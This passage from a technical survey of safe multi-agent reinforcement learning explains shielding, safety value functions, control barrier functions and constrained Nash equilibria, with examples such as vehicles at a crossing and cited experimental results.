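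Without communication, each vehicle $i$ needs its own set of permitted actions, $U_i$. The vehicles choose independently, so every pair in $U_1 \times U_2$ must be safe. The number of pairs is $|U_1| \times |U_2|$, which can only be 1, 2 or 4. Four pairs would include the crash, so at most two can be permitted. Either vehicle 1 chooses freely and vehicle 2 must always wait in that state, or the reverse.

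The priority can differ between states, though. If both vehicles can see a clock, vehicle 1 can have priority in even seconds and vehicle 2 in odd ones.

For a cooperative team that observes the full state, separate shields need not reduce the reward. Once a central shield has removed the unsafe joint actions, no cost limit remains, so some deterministic joint policy is optimal and there is no duality gap. Separate shields that permit exactly that policy's actions would preserve its reward. However, designers build shields before anyone knows which joint actions earn the most reward.

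### Central and factored shields

The central shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues checks each joint action before the agents carry it out. If the action is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and it penalises the agents whose actions it changed. Suppose the left robot in the corridor stays put and the right robot tries to enter its cell. The shield makes the right robot stay as well and gives it a penalty of 1.

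The game grows exponentially with the number of agents, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. Their factored shields divide the map into blocks, with one shield for the agents in each block. An agent can cross a border only if its current shield lets it leave and the next one lets it enter. Otherwise it takes a default action, such as staying put. Each shield must therefore account for agents that are not allowed to leave, and keep other agents out of a cell until its occupant has left. The default action also has to be safe wherever a crossing can be blocked, so the method suits robots that can stop at once but not aircraft.

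The table shows results for two agents with separate targets on four grid maps. The agents learned with CQ-learning, in which they act independently except where conflicts arise. The figures are averages over ten training runs, each followed by ten evaluation episodes.

| Map | Reward: no shield / central / factored | Steps to target: no shield / central / factored | Collisions: no shield / either shield |
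|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 89.5 / 93.9 / 93.7 | 8.7 / 7.0 / 7.3 | 0.4 / 0 |
| Pentagon | 89.0 / 88.4 / 84.9 | 11.0 / 12.1 / 13.2 | 0.2 / 0 |
| MIT | 30.4 / 73.9 / 38.0 | 42.9 / 28.4 / 30.0 | 0.9 / 0 |
| SUNY | 84.8 / 88.4 / 83.8 | 14.0 / 12.0 / 14.0 | 0.3 / 0 |

The central shield raised the reward on three maps. Agents with factored shields always earned less than those with the central one, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues attribute partly to delays when agents switch shields. With independent learners, higher collision penalties without a shield didn't reliably prevent collisions, and on two maps the agents stopped pursuing their targets.

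Factored shields also worked for four agents in two navigation tasks, where a central shield was infeasible. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other, while shielded agents never collided. In the task with more collisions, the unshielded agents earned more reward. Every shield took at most two minutes to build. However, a factored shield still requires the intended actions of all the agents in its block, so the agents depend on instant communication whenever they act.

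### Splitting a central shield

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove this communication by splitting a finished central shield into one local shield per agent. For each state, their algorithm starts with a single safe joint action. It then tries adding individual actions one at a time, and keeps each one only if every new joint action it allows is safe.

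Suppose the algorithm starts with both vehicles waiting at the crossing. Adding "go" for vehicle 1 creates one new pair of actions, in which vehicle 1 goes and vehicle 2 waits. This pair is safe, so vehicle 1 may now go or wait. Adding "go" for vehicle 2 would create two new pairs, including the one in which both vehicles go and crash, so the algorithm rejects the addition. Vehicle 1 gets the right of way only because the algorithm checked it first.

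A shield may also need to track past events, and a local shield has to do this without access to the other agents' actions. Melcer and colleagues give the example of agents that each control a valve and observe only the flow of water. If water sometimes fails to flow through an open valve, the other agents can't tell whether that valve is open or closed. The algorithm therefore also rejects any action that would leave the agents unsure which state the shield is in.

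A central shield permits at least one joint action in every state the team can reach, so this method always produces local shields. Whatever the agents choose, the central shield would have permitted the resulting joint action. The guarantee requires all agents to observe the same safety-relevant information. The method also starts from a central shield, which still takes exponential computation to build.

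In the experiments by Melcer and colleagues, agents with local shields never violated the specification and performed about as well as agents with central shields. A poster by Melcer (2024) reports that shielded agents had no collisions during training or evaluation on grid tasks, one of which involved momentum. Unshielded agents collided thousands of times during training.

### Promises in a fixed order

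In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) avoid a central shield by solving a small safety game for each agent, limited to the variables that agent observes.

One of the two test systems is a line of ten cars, numbered from back to front, in which every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres. The front car acts at random, and agents control the other nine. Each agent observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Once a second, it brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates.

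Solving the nine games separately fails at first, because no shield for car 2 can work if car 1 may do anything. Car 1 can hit car 2 from behind, and after the crash car 2 stands still and can't control the gap in front of it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore build the shields in order. Car 1's shield protects the gap between cars 1 and 2 without relying on any other shield. Car 2's shield can then rely on car 1's, car 3's on the first two, and so on up the line. The reasoning isn't circular, because no shield relies on a later one. The cars don't need to communicate on the road.

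Local shields take far less time to synthesise than a central one. Brorholt and colleagues tried to build a central shield for only three cars, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3 per cent of the work done. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local ones took 3 seconds. For the full range of gaps, a local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could use a copy of it.

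The other system is a chemical plant with ten agents, each controlling the flow into one tank. No tank may overflow, and the two tanks that supply customers must not run empty. An agent can't keep one of these two tanks filled if the tanks that feed it run dry, so Brorholt and colleagues required every agent to guarantee that its own tank won't run empty. Building the agents' shields took less than a second.

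The agents were trained one after another, which is possible when each agent depends only on agents that have already finished training. The shielded cars had no violations during evaluation. Their cost, the sum of the gaps, was as low as 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random driving. The best policy from unshielded MAPPO had a lower cost of 16,854, but only by following closely and risking a crash. In the plant, the shielded agents' lowest cost was 172, compared with 291 for MAPPO.

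The method requires designers to find suitable promises and put them in order by hand. Brorholt and colleagues leave the automatic search for promises to future work.

### Contracts that agents keep together

A fixed order doesn't suit agents that rely on each other. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) instead uses contracts, each containing one promise per agent. Each agent may rely on all the others' promises at once.

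In the Pressure Plate task, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. The specification requires the runner to always have a way back until the task is complete. The runner can't guarantee this alone, because another agent might step off its plate and shut a door behind it. A shield that accounts for this risk keeps the runner away from the doors. If the other two agents guarantee that they will stay on their plates, the runner can safely go through.

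Mutual reliance could be circular, with each agent keeping its promise only if the others keep theirs. Adalat and colleagues avoid this by checking the whole contract in a single safety game:

1. They check that the promises together imply the team's specification.
2. They convert each promise into an automaton and combine the automata with the model.
3. They compute the safe set, from which the team can keep every promise for ever.
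4. In each state of that set, they give every agent a set of permitted actions such that every combination leads back into the safe set.
5. They certify the contract if the team's starting state is in the safe set.

Their opening example is an abstract version of the crossing. If each vehicle may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must wait, which leaves one joint action. A contract that commits vehicle 2 to waiting lets vehicle 1 go or wait. This permits two joint actions, the most that separate shields can allow. Splitting a central shield would permit the same two.

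The advantage of contracts is that the agents can learn which one to use. One contract gives vehicle 1 the right of way, and another gives it to vehicle 2. Before training, the algorithm builds a library of certified contracts. During training, the agents use one contract for five or ten episodes at a time. The selection rule favours contracts that have recently earned a high team reward, and in most tasks it adds a bonus for contracts with few recent trials. The agents switch contracts only between episodes, so each episode is safe throughout.

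If the library contains a contract that permits the best deterministic safe policy, shielding doesn't lower the best attainable reward. Adalat and colleagues don't prove that the selection rule finds this contract. The agents must agree on the current contract during training, but afterwards they don't need to communicate as long as each can work out its permitted actions from its own observations.

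Adalat and colleagues tested contracts on six cooperative tasks, with three training runs per method. The last column gives training times for independent PPO agents.

| Task | Learning agents | What must never happen | Contracts checked / certified | Hours with contracts / without shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 2 | an unsafe gap | 12,001 / 22 | 0.73 / 0.72 |
| Connector | 2 | one agent blocks another's reserved route | 4,097 / 81 | 0.88 / 0.81 |
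| Flatland | 2 | a train gets stuck in a deadlock | 4,097 / 337 | 1.04 / 1.04 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | a failed attempt to collect food | 4,097 / 390 | 0.80 / 0.73 |
| Pressure Plate | 3 | the runner loses its way back | 2 / 1 | 0.85 / 0.81 |
| RWARE | 2 | an empty robot blocks a loaded one in a queue | 1,369 / 16 | 0.96 / 0.90 |

The times exclude building the library, and Adalat and colleagues don't report how long that took. Safety in these tests follows from the certificates, so the main results concern reward, which the paper shows only as curves. Agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with individual shields that don't rely on teammates, and came close to the reward of a centrally controlled team with a central shield.

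The experiments provide less evidence about how contracts compare with splitting a central shield. For Connector, RWARE and Pressure Plate, no usable shields exist if teammates may do anything. But Adalat and colleagues trained teams with central shields in all three, and splitting those would also produce local shields if the agents share the relevant observations. In RWARE, no contract in the library required more than the specification, so the benefit came from checking all the agents' permissions together, which splitting also does. In Pressure Plate, only one contract passed, so the agents did not have to learn which contract to choose.

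### When agents see different things

If agents have different observations, a local shield can permit an action only if it is safe in every state that its agent considers possible. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) shows that some ways of dividing permissions then fail. In its example, two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. The team is safe if agent 2 always picks the first action, because agent 1 can adapt to the state. Fixing agent 1's action instead fails, because agent 2 would have to adapt to a difference it can't see.

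The algorithm searches for a workable division with a SAT solver, a program that looks for yes-or-no choices that satisfy a set of conditions. The general problem is undecidable, so the algorithm sometimes reports failure even though a shield exists. Such failures occur before training, when no agent is at risk.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives local shields a memory. In its simplest example, two agents on a grid observe nothing, so a shield that uses only the current observation can't distinguish one step from the next. The designer instead writes a sequence of safe positions that takes both agents to their targets. Each local shield keeps track of the step and permits only the next planned move, which is safe but leaves the agents nothing to learn.

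In general, the designer describes which states the team may enter next, possibly depending on the current state. Software compiles the description into a global shield and then into local ones. Each local shield tracks which states of the global shield are consistent with its agent's observations so far, and permits only actions acceptable in all of those states. If no such action exists, the shield fails.

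Yang and Yoshida tested two designs on small grids with obstacles, where agents chose at random among the permitted actions. The cautious design applies one rule in all situations, while the flexible design distinguishes cases by what the agents jointly observe. The table gives percentages of runs.

| Grid, agents, range of sight | No shield: collided / all reached targets | Cautious: all reached targets | Flexible: shield failed / all reached targets |
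|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, 2 agents, 2 cells | 72.7 / 27.3 | 5.1 | 0 / 92.9 |
| 4×4, 2 agents, 1 cell | 72.7 / 27.3 | 5.5 | 0 / 90.6 |
| 4×4, 2 agents, none | 72.7 / 27.3 | 4.6 | 32.5 / 29.5 |
| 3×3, 3 agents, 1 cell | 98.6 / 1.5 | 1.7 | 36.3 / 29.2 |
| 4×4, 3 agents, 1 cell | 96.9 / 3.1 | 0.6 | 41.4 / 25.6 |
| 4×4, 3 agents, 2 cells | 96.9 / 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 / 53.3 |

Neither design allowed a collision. The cautious shield did this mostly by keeping agents where they were. The flexible shield let them move, but it failed in 41 per cent of runs with three agents and a sight range of one cell on the larger grid. A failure leaves an agent partway through a task with no action known to be safe, but a real vehicle would still have to do something. Yang and Yoshida therefore use a model checker, a program that analyses every behaviour the model allows, to calculate the best-case and worst-case probabilities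 of failure before deployment.

Yang and Yoshida also trained two agents on a 3×3 grid with a sight range of one cell, where the shields never failed. Shielded agents had no collisions during training. Those with the flexible shield reached their targets most often, and those with the cautious shield did little better than agents moving at random. They don't report how long the shields took to build.

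### Agents with other goals or no shield

Shields don't require agents to share a reward. If every combination of permitted actions is safe, an agent can pursue any goal within its permitted actions without causing a violation. In ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' grid tests, the agents had separate rewards for reaching their own targets.

The results about reward don't carry over to agents with different goals, because Adalat and colleagues' theorem and selection rule both concern the team's total reward. If each vehicle at the crossing maximises only its own reward, each prefers the contract that gives it the right of way. A central shield faces the same conflict when both vehicles try to go, because stopping either one would prevent a collision. Safety also doesn't ensure progress, since a rival can block a corridor for ever without breaking a rule against collisions.

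The guarantee can fail if another agent doesn't run its shield. In their 2024 paper, Melcer and colleagues explicitly assume that all agents follow the protocol. Suppose vehicle 1 has the right of way, and vehicle 2 ignores its shield and goes. Vehicle 1's shield still permits it to go, so the two can crash. If instead vehicle 1 has no shield, they can't crash, because vehicle 2's shield always makes it wait.

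Ordered shields limit the damage when one agent acts without its shield, because in the proof by Brorholt and colleagues each agent's guarantee depends only on its own shield and those earlier in the order. If car 5 drives without a shield, cars 1 to 4 behind it still keep a safe gap to the car ahead. But car 5 may hit car 6, and the guarantees for cars 6 to 9 no longer hold. With a contract, one broken promise can void the guarantee for the whole team. In Pressure Plate, for example, an agent that steps off its plate can trap the runner.

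Designers can shield an agent against other agents that have no shields by treating those agents as part of the environment, as Brorholt and colleagues do with the front car. The model must then include everything those agents might do, so the shield becomes a safety filter against an opponent. At the crossing, such a shield would never let vehicle 1 go.

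## How can moving agents stay safe at every step?

A shield for a grid can check every state in advance, but robots and vehicles have continuous positions and speeds, so their states cannot all be listed. Designers instead describe the set of safe states with a function, which they write by hand or train from data.

### Collision-free but already doomed

Suppose two robots drive towards each other in a narrow corridor at 2 metres per second, and each can slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second. Each needs 2 metres to stop, so together they need 4. If they are only 3 metres apart, they can't avoid a collision. This state would still satisfy a rule that only forbids collisions, because they haven't collided yet.

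Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, a paper they later revised, build their method around this problem. They write the constraint as $h(x) \ge 0$, where $h$ could be the distance between two robots minus the smallest distance allowed. The safe set contains every state from which some joint policy can keep $h \ge 0$ for ever. To find it, they define the safety value of a joint policy $\pi$ as

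$$V_h^\pi(x) = \inf_{t \ge 0}\; \gamma_h^{\,t+1}\, h(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x,$$

where $x_t$ is the state after $t$ steps and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor below 1. An ordinary value function adds up rewards or costs, so many good steps can make up for a crash. The safety value takes the worst discounted step instead. It is at least zero exactly when $\pi$ keeps the constraint for ever from $x$. It also satisfies a recursion, which makes it learnable:

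$$V_h^\pi(x) = \gamma_h \min\{h(x),\, V_h^\pi(x')\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state.

The example on shields, in which a vehicle brakes in front of a wall, illustrates this. Let $h$ be the gap minus 1, so that a gap of 0 is a violation, and let $\gamma_h = 0.9$. At speed 3 with a gap of 3, braking leads to gaps of 1 and then 0. The discounted terms are 1.8, 0 and −0.729, so the safety value is −0.729 and the state is doomed. At speed 1 with the same gap, the vehicle can stop at once and keep its gap of 3. The terms then fall from 1.8 to 1.62 and on towards 0, so the safety value is 0.

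Under this definition, every safe state has a value of 0, because discounting shrinks any bounded positive margin to 0 over time. So the value separates safe states from doomed ones but doesn't measure how much room a safe state has left.

### Improving safety one agent at a time

Checking every joint action takes too much computation for large teams, so Li and Azizan let the agents take turns in a random order. In each state, the first agent picks the action with the best resulting safety value while the others keep their current actions. The second agent then does the same, given the first agent's new choice, and so on. For ten agents with five actions each, this takes 50 comparisons per state instead of nearly ten million.

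An agent can always keep its old action, so the safety value never falls in any state. The process therefore settles at a Nash equilibrium for the safety value.

Such an equilibrium can miss part of the safe set. Suppose two robots carry a beam straight towards a pillar. If both steer left, they pass it. If only one steers, the beam falls, which counts as a worse violation than hitting the pillar. A team that starts with both robots going straight never changes, because neither robot can improve the outcome alone. The method then classifies the state as doomed, and the robots hit a pillar they could have avoided. Li and Azizan acknowledge that the set they find depends on the starting policy and the order of updates. With exact calculations, the method may classify a safe state as doomed, but it never classifies a doomed state as safe.

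### Earning reward inside the safe set

Each agent also has a second policy for the task. Inside the safe set found so far, the agents may take only joint actions whose next state has a safety value of at least zero. From there, the safety policies could take over and keep the team safe. Outside the set, the agents follow their safety policies because they have not found a safe way to pursue reward.

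Inside the set, the agents again take turns. Each one picks the action with the highest expected team reward among those that are safe given its teammates' current choices. Suppose both vehicles at the crossing are waiting and vehicle 1 updates first. Going and waiting are both safe, and it goes because that has the higher expected team reward. Vehicle 2 must then keep waiting. Each agent always has a safe action, because every update leaves the joint action safe and the next agent can keep its current action.

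Here, an action is safe only in combination with the teammates' current policies, whereas splitting a shield lets an agent choose freely from its own set of permitted actions.

The known safe set never shrinks from one round to the next, and Li and Azizan prove that the task policies converge to a constrained Nash equilibrium. A much better joint policy may still exist, as in the earlier game where two agents settled for a reward of 5 instead of 20. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, deterministic movement and exact calculations. The policies take the full state as input.

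### From the theorem to MADAC

Robots with continuous motion need an approximation, which Li and Azizan call multi-agent dual actor-critic (MADAC). Neural networks estimate the reward value and the safety value, and each agent has one network for each of its two policies. MADAC can't list the safe actions in a continuous space, so it penalises unsafe actions instead of banning them. To do this, it returns to a Lagrange multiplier, a learned weight used to add the estimated safety value to the training objective. Li and Azizan state that MADAC does not, in general, inherit the strict convergence guarantees.

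Because of how the safety value is defined, a tiny estimation error can make MADAC misclassify a state. MADAC treats a state as safe if its estimated value is at least zero, and the true value of every safe state is exactly zero. An unsafe state's value can be very close to that. With $\gamma_h = 0.9$, a violation of size 1 that is 50 steps away gives a value of about −0.005. Li and Azizan's definition omits a term, common in related work, that would give higher values to safe states with a larger safety margin, though they note that their method extends to definitions that include it.

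They tested MADAC on three simulated robots, each divided among agents in two ways.

| Robot | Agents | What must hold at every step |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 or 3 | torso angle between −0.3 and 0.3, speed at most 2.5 |
| Walker2D | 2 or 3 | torso height between 1.0 and 1.8, speed at most 1.5 |
| Ant | 2 or 4 | torso height between 0.2 and 1.0, cosine of the tilt angle at least −0.7, no contact with the walls |

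The limits vary in strictness. For example, the ant robot is allowed to tilt up to 134 degrees, so it breaks that limit only when it is close to lying on its back.

Over five training runs per task, MADAC earned more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on all three robots. It violated the constraints less often than MAPPO-Lagrangian on Walker2D and Ant, and about as often on HalfCheetah. MACPO did worst and didn't learn a policy without violations even on HalfCheetah. On Ant, MADAC earned about as much reward as HASAC, a method without safety limits, with far fewer violations.

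Some of MADAC's advantage in reward may have nothing to do with its treatment of safety, because it builds on HASAC, which earned much more on Ant than HAPPO, the other method without safety limits. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian are also hard to compare with MADAC because they train against a limit on total expected cost, while the tests measured violations of constraints on individual states. The results are training curves averaged over runs, which don't show how many episodes were free of violations. MADAC was unsafe while it learned. On HalfCheetah, it first learned to run fast, broke the limits heavily, and only later slowed down.

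### Barrier functions

Control theory has an older approach, which limits how quickly agents may use up their remaining safety margin. A control barrier function is a function $h$ of the state that is negative in every dangerous state. At each moment, the agents must choose actions that satisfy

$$\dot h + \alpha(h) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If $h$ starts at zero or above and the condition always holds, $h$ never becomes negative.

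Suppose two robots face each other with $h = 0.8$ metres to spare beyond their minimum distance, and each can set its speed instantly. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the condition limits the sum of their closing speeds:

$$v_1 + v_2 \le h = 0.8.$$

If the agents cooperate, each may advance at 0.4 metres per second. If they keep moving at the highest speed permitted at each moment, 0.29 metres of the margin remain after one second, and each may then advance at only about 0.15 metres per second. They keep slowing down and never use up the margin.

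Now suppose robot 2 advances at 1 metre per second regardless of what robot 1 does. Robot 1 must then satisfy $v_1 \le 0.8 - 1 = -0.2$, so it has to retreat at 0.2 metres per second or faster. As the margin shrinks, the required retreat speed rises towards 1. If robot 1's top speed in reverse is 0.5, it can no longer meet the condition after about half a second, and robot 2 eventually hits it. $h$ is therefore a valid barrier only if the agents always have an available action that satisfies the condition. Otherwise, the states with $h \ge 0$ include some from which a collision is unavoidable.

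Limited braking causes the same problem even when no agent misbehaves. *Collision-Aware Density-Driven Control of Multi-Agent Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (2025) handles it with a second barrier, which lowers the permitted speed towards an obstacle as an agent approaches. A robot that can slow by 1 metre per second every second could drive at up to 2 metres per second when 2 metres from a wall, but only up to 1 metre per second when half a metre away.

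A barrier can work with any learned policy. The policy proposes an action, and a safety filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the barrier conditions. For many systems, including most robots, these conditions are linear in the action, so the filter can find the replacement quickly by solving a quadratic programme.

### Who gives way?

The condition $v_1 + v_2 \le h$ restricts only the sum, so the robots still have to divide the allowed speed between them. If they can't communicate, they can agree beforehand that neither will advance faster than $h/2$. Each can then choose its speed independently. But if robot 2 is parked, robot 1 could safely advance at 0.8, while the agreement limits it to 0.4. Separate shields have the same drawback.

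A filter with access to both robots' intended speeds can divide the slowing between them more flexibly. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) describes a filter that gives each agent a weight that determines how far it departs from its preferred action. Suppose both robots have an intended speed of 1, so the barrier condition requires their combined speed to fall by 1.2, and the filter minimises the weighted sum of squared changes. With equal weights, each robot slows by 0.6, to 0.4. If robot 1's change has twice the weight, robot 1 slows by 0.4, to 0.6, and robot 2 slows by 0.8, to 0.2. Both solutions satisfy the barrier condition, so the weights affect fairness and efficiency but not safety.

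An equal split can also require more than an agent can do. Suppose a van can brake at up to 1 and a small robot at up to 4, and avoiding a collision takes a combined 4. The van can't brake at its equal share of 2, although together the two can brake at 5. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, choose the split that leaves as much spare capacity as possible for the agent with the least. Here the van would brake at 0.5 and the robot at 3.5, leaving each with 0.5 to spare.

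With more agents, constraints that are easy to satisfy one by one can conflict. A robot between two others might have to move right at a speed of at least 1 to avoid one neighbour, and left at a speed of at least 1 to avoid the other. Sah and Keshavan give an exact test for such conflicts. If each constraint $k$ has the form $\sum_i G_{k,i}u_i + b_k \ge 0$, where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s action, the reserve is

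$$M(x) = \min_{\lambda}\, \max_{u}\, \sum_k \lambda_k\Big(\sum_i G_{k,i}u_i + b_k\Big),$$

where the weights $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1. A joint action that satisfies every constraint exists exactly when $M(x) \ge 0$. For the robot in the middle, the constraints are $u - 1 \ge 0$ and $-u - 1 \ge 0$. Equal weights give −1 whatever $u$ is, so the reserve is −1, and a stronger motor wouldn't help. The neighbours have to give way.

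In 320 paired simulations, Sah and Keshavan's division of effort reduced the share of control steps without a solution from about 50 per cent to 6.2 per cent, and the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 out of 160 to 24 out of 160. Violations still occurred in 15 per cent of runs, partly because the test covers only the present moment. A team can have a safe action now but none a second later, which is the problem of doomed states again.

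### Learning a barrier from data

Valid barriers are very hard to write by hand for robots with complicated motion. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural barrier and a policy together in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*. Each agent's barrier takes the agent's own state and the states of nearby agents as input. Training penalises the networks if the barrier is negative at a starting state, if it is not negative in a dangerous state, or if the policy lets it fall too quickly.

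Qin and colleagues describe the barrier conditions as a contract. They prove that if all agents start with barrier values of at least zero and always meet the conditions, no two agents collide, even without a central controller. Each agent's condition depends partly on how its neighbours move, so an agent can't always meet it alone. Policies trained with 8 agents worked with up to 1,024, a limit set by a laptop's computing power. Qin and colleagues report low but not zero collision rates at this scale.

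Later methods represent the team as a graph, with agents as nodes and links between nearby agents. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) summarises two of them. GCBF learns a graph-based barrier and a decentralised policy. Its successor, GCBF+, also accounts for the robots' motor limits and uses a barrier-based filter to guide training. The paper also extends the idea to mixed teams by making the barrier depend on how each robot can move.

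The same barrier can serve teams of different sizes because it depends only on a neighbourhood. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) defines the GCBF+ barrier over the states of $M$ agents and requires its condition to hold in every team of at least $M$. The paper tests scaling with other agents as the only hazards, because GCBF+ is known to deadlock when there are obstacles.

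Recent results show a similar trade-off between safety and progress. In *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (2026), a barrier-based layer corrects the actions of learned policies. The agents had no collisions at any team size tested, but their success rate fell from 88 to 68 per cent as the team grew. The first agents to arrive took up the space around the targets, and the safety layer kept the rest out until they ran out of time. Without the layer, collisions rose sharply and success also fell.

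### What does a learned certificate prove?

The barrier theorem applies only if its conditions hold in every state the agents can reach, but training checks only a sample of those states. A network that meets the conditions at every sampled state may still violate them at others. A test without collisions is good evidence of safety in similar situations, but it does not prove that the agents are safe in every state they can reach.

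Qin and colleagues give a statistical bound for unseen data, but it covers only data from the same distribution as the training data. A deployed policy's actions affect which states the agents reach, so the distribution may differ. To reduce this mismatch, the researchers repeatedly collected data with the latest policy and trained on it. They argue that the difference becomes negligible once training settles, but leave a guarantee for the deployed system to future work.

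In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) prove safety for a single agent by certifying only a small region around a resting point, where a simple controller keeps the agent safe. A learned backup policy tries to return the agent to this region from elsewhere. At each step, the method simulates the backup policy from the current state. If the simulated path reaches the region in time without violating a safety constraint, the state is safe, regardless of how the backup policy was trained. A filter then restricts the task policy to actions that keep such a path available.

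A poor backup policy therefore makes the safe set smaller but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. On a lane-keeping task and a simulated quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state, the method was safe in every test and earned more reward than the alternatives. The proof assumes that the system's dynamics are deterministic and known exactly, and that the agent starts in a state from which the backup policy works. A version for several agents would also have to predict what the others do during the simulated return, which would be possible if, for example, they had all agreed to follow known backup policies.

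### Rivals who accept the same limit

Barrier conditions concern only what the agents do, so agents with different goals can share one. Meng, Li and Pavel (2026), in *Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions*, study players who each minimise their own cost while all of them respect shared limits $Gx \le H$ on their joint decision $x$. Standard primal-dual methods lead the players to a constrained Nash equilibrium, but the players may break the limits on the way. Meng and colleagues choose the multipliers so that, at every moment,

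$$\frac{d}{dt}(Gx - H) \le -\alpha\,(Gx - H).$$

If companies share a market with a capacity of 10 and together supply 9, then with $\alpha = 1$ their total supply may grow at a rate of at most 1. At 9.9, it may grow at a rate of at most 0.1. This is the same rule as for the two approaching robots, with spare capacity in place of spare distance. The companies exchange multipliers with their neighbours until their multipliers for the shared capacity are all equal.

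Meng and colleagues prove that players who start within the limits never leave them, and that their decisions converge to the equilibrium with a common price. The limits must be linear, and the communication network must connect all players. Each player's cost must be convex in its own decision, and the players' cost gradients must satisfy a stronger condition that makes the equilibrium unique. Convergence also requires a large enough $\alpha$.

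A second version is for players who see only their neighbours' decisions and estimate the rest. The limits hold even while those estimates are wrong, because the players calculate their use of the shared capacity from their actual decisions. Wrong estimates affect only the players' calculations of their own costs.

In a simulation of four companies and three product markets, a standard primal-dual method briefly exceeded a capacity limit, while both versions of the new method stayed within every limit. Another method, which adds a steep penalty near the limits, drifted away from the equilibrium even when it started there, and returned only later.

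The proof for players who control only the acceleration of their decisions is flawed because its theorem requires only that the starting decisions be within the limits. The starting rates of change must also be low enough, just as a robot near a wall must already be driving slowly. Suppose the total is 9.9, the limit is 10, and the total is rising at a rate of 1. If both of the method's rate parameters equal 1, the rule lets the total reach about 10.3 before it comes back down.

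The method also differs from reinforcement learning because the players know their own cost functions instead of learning them by trial and error. Each player's multiplier depends on its neighbours' multipliers at the same instant. The proof assumes continuous time and multipliers that all settle immediately, whereas real players would need several rounds of messages before each move. Meng and colleagues list discrete time and nonlinear limits as open problems. A limit on the distance between robots in a plane is nonlinear, so the theorem doesn't yet cover collision avoidance there. The theorem also requires every player to follow the rule. A company that ignored its multiplier could push the total over the limit, just as the robot that advances at 1 regardless can hit one that can't retreat fast enough.

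## What counts as a safe outcome when agents have different goals?

When agents have different rewards, and so disagree about which joint policy is best, the usual target is a constrained Nash equilibrium. The companies in Meng and colleagues' simulated market reach such an equilibrium.

### One agent's policy restricts another's

Given the other agents' policies $\pi_{-i}$, agent $i$'s permitted policies are those that keep it within its limit:

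$$\Pi_i(\pi_{-i}) = \{\pi_i : J_{c_i}(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \le d_i\}.$$

A product policy $\pi^*$ is a constrained Nash equilibrium if every agent is within its limit and, for every agent $i$,

$$J_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for all } \pi_i' \in \Pi_i(\pi_{-i}^*).$$

Here, the set of policies an agent may choose from depends on what the others do, whereas in an ordinary game it is fixed. Suppose the probability that both vehicles go at the crossing must not exceed 10 per cent. If vehicle 2 goes 20 per cent of the time, vehicle 1 may go up to 50 per cent of the time, but if vehicle 2 goes 40 per cent of the time, vehicle 1 may go at most 25 per cent of the time. Each vehicle therefore needs information about the other's behaviour to determine which policies it is allowed to use.

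Agents can also share a limit, even when they are opponents. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study a game in which one player tries to raise a reward, the other tries to lower it, and their combined costs must stay within one budget. At equilibrium, neither player can benefit from changing strategy alone without breaking the budget.

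If each agent has its own limit instead, an agent may change its policy as long as it stays within its own limit, even if the change makes another agent exceed theirs. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that such a game may have no equilibrium. In its example, two players each pick a number between 0 and 1 and want their own number to be low, but each player's limit requires the other's number to be at least 0.5.

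Two factories could be in this position if each draws water that only the other pollutes. When both filter enough of their waste, either will stop filtering because its own water stays clean. The other factory is then over its limit and can't do anything about it. If both limits applied to both players, 0.5 each would be an equilibrium, because neither player could go lower without breaking a limit.

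### When does an equilibrium exist?

Altman and Shwartz proved the basic existence result for constrained Markov games in 2000. As Singh and Hemachandra (2012), in *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria*, restate it, a constrained Nash equilibrium exists under these conditions:

- The game has finitely many agents, states and actions.
- The strong Slater condition holds: each agent can meet its own limits with room to spare, whatever the others do.
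- If the costs are long-run averages instead of discounted sums, the system can get from every state to every other, whatever policies the agents follow.

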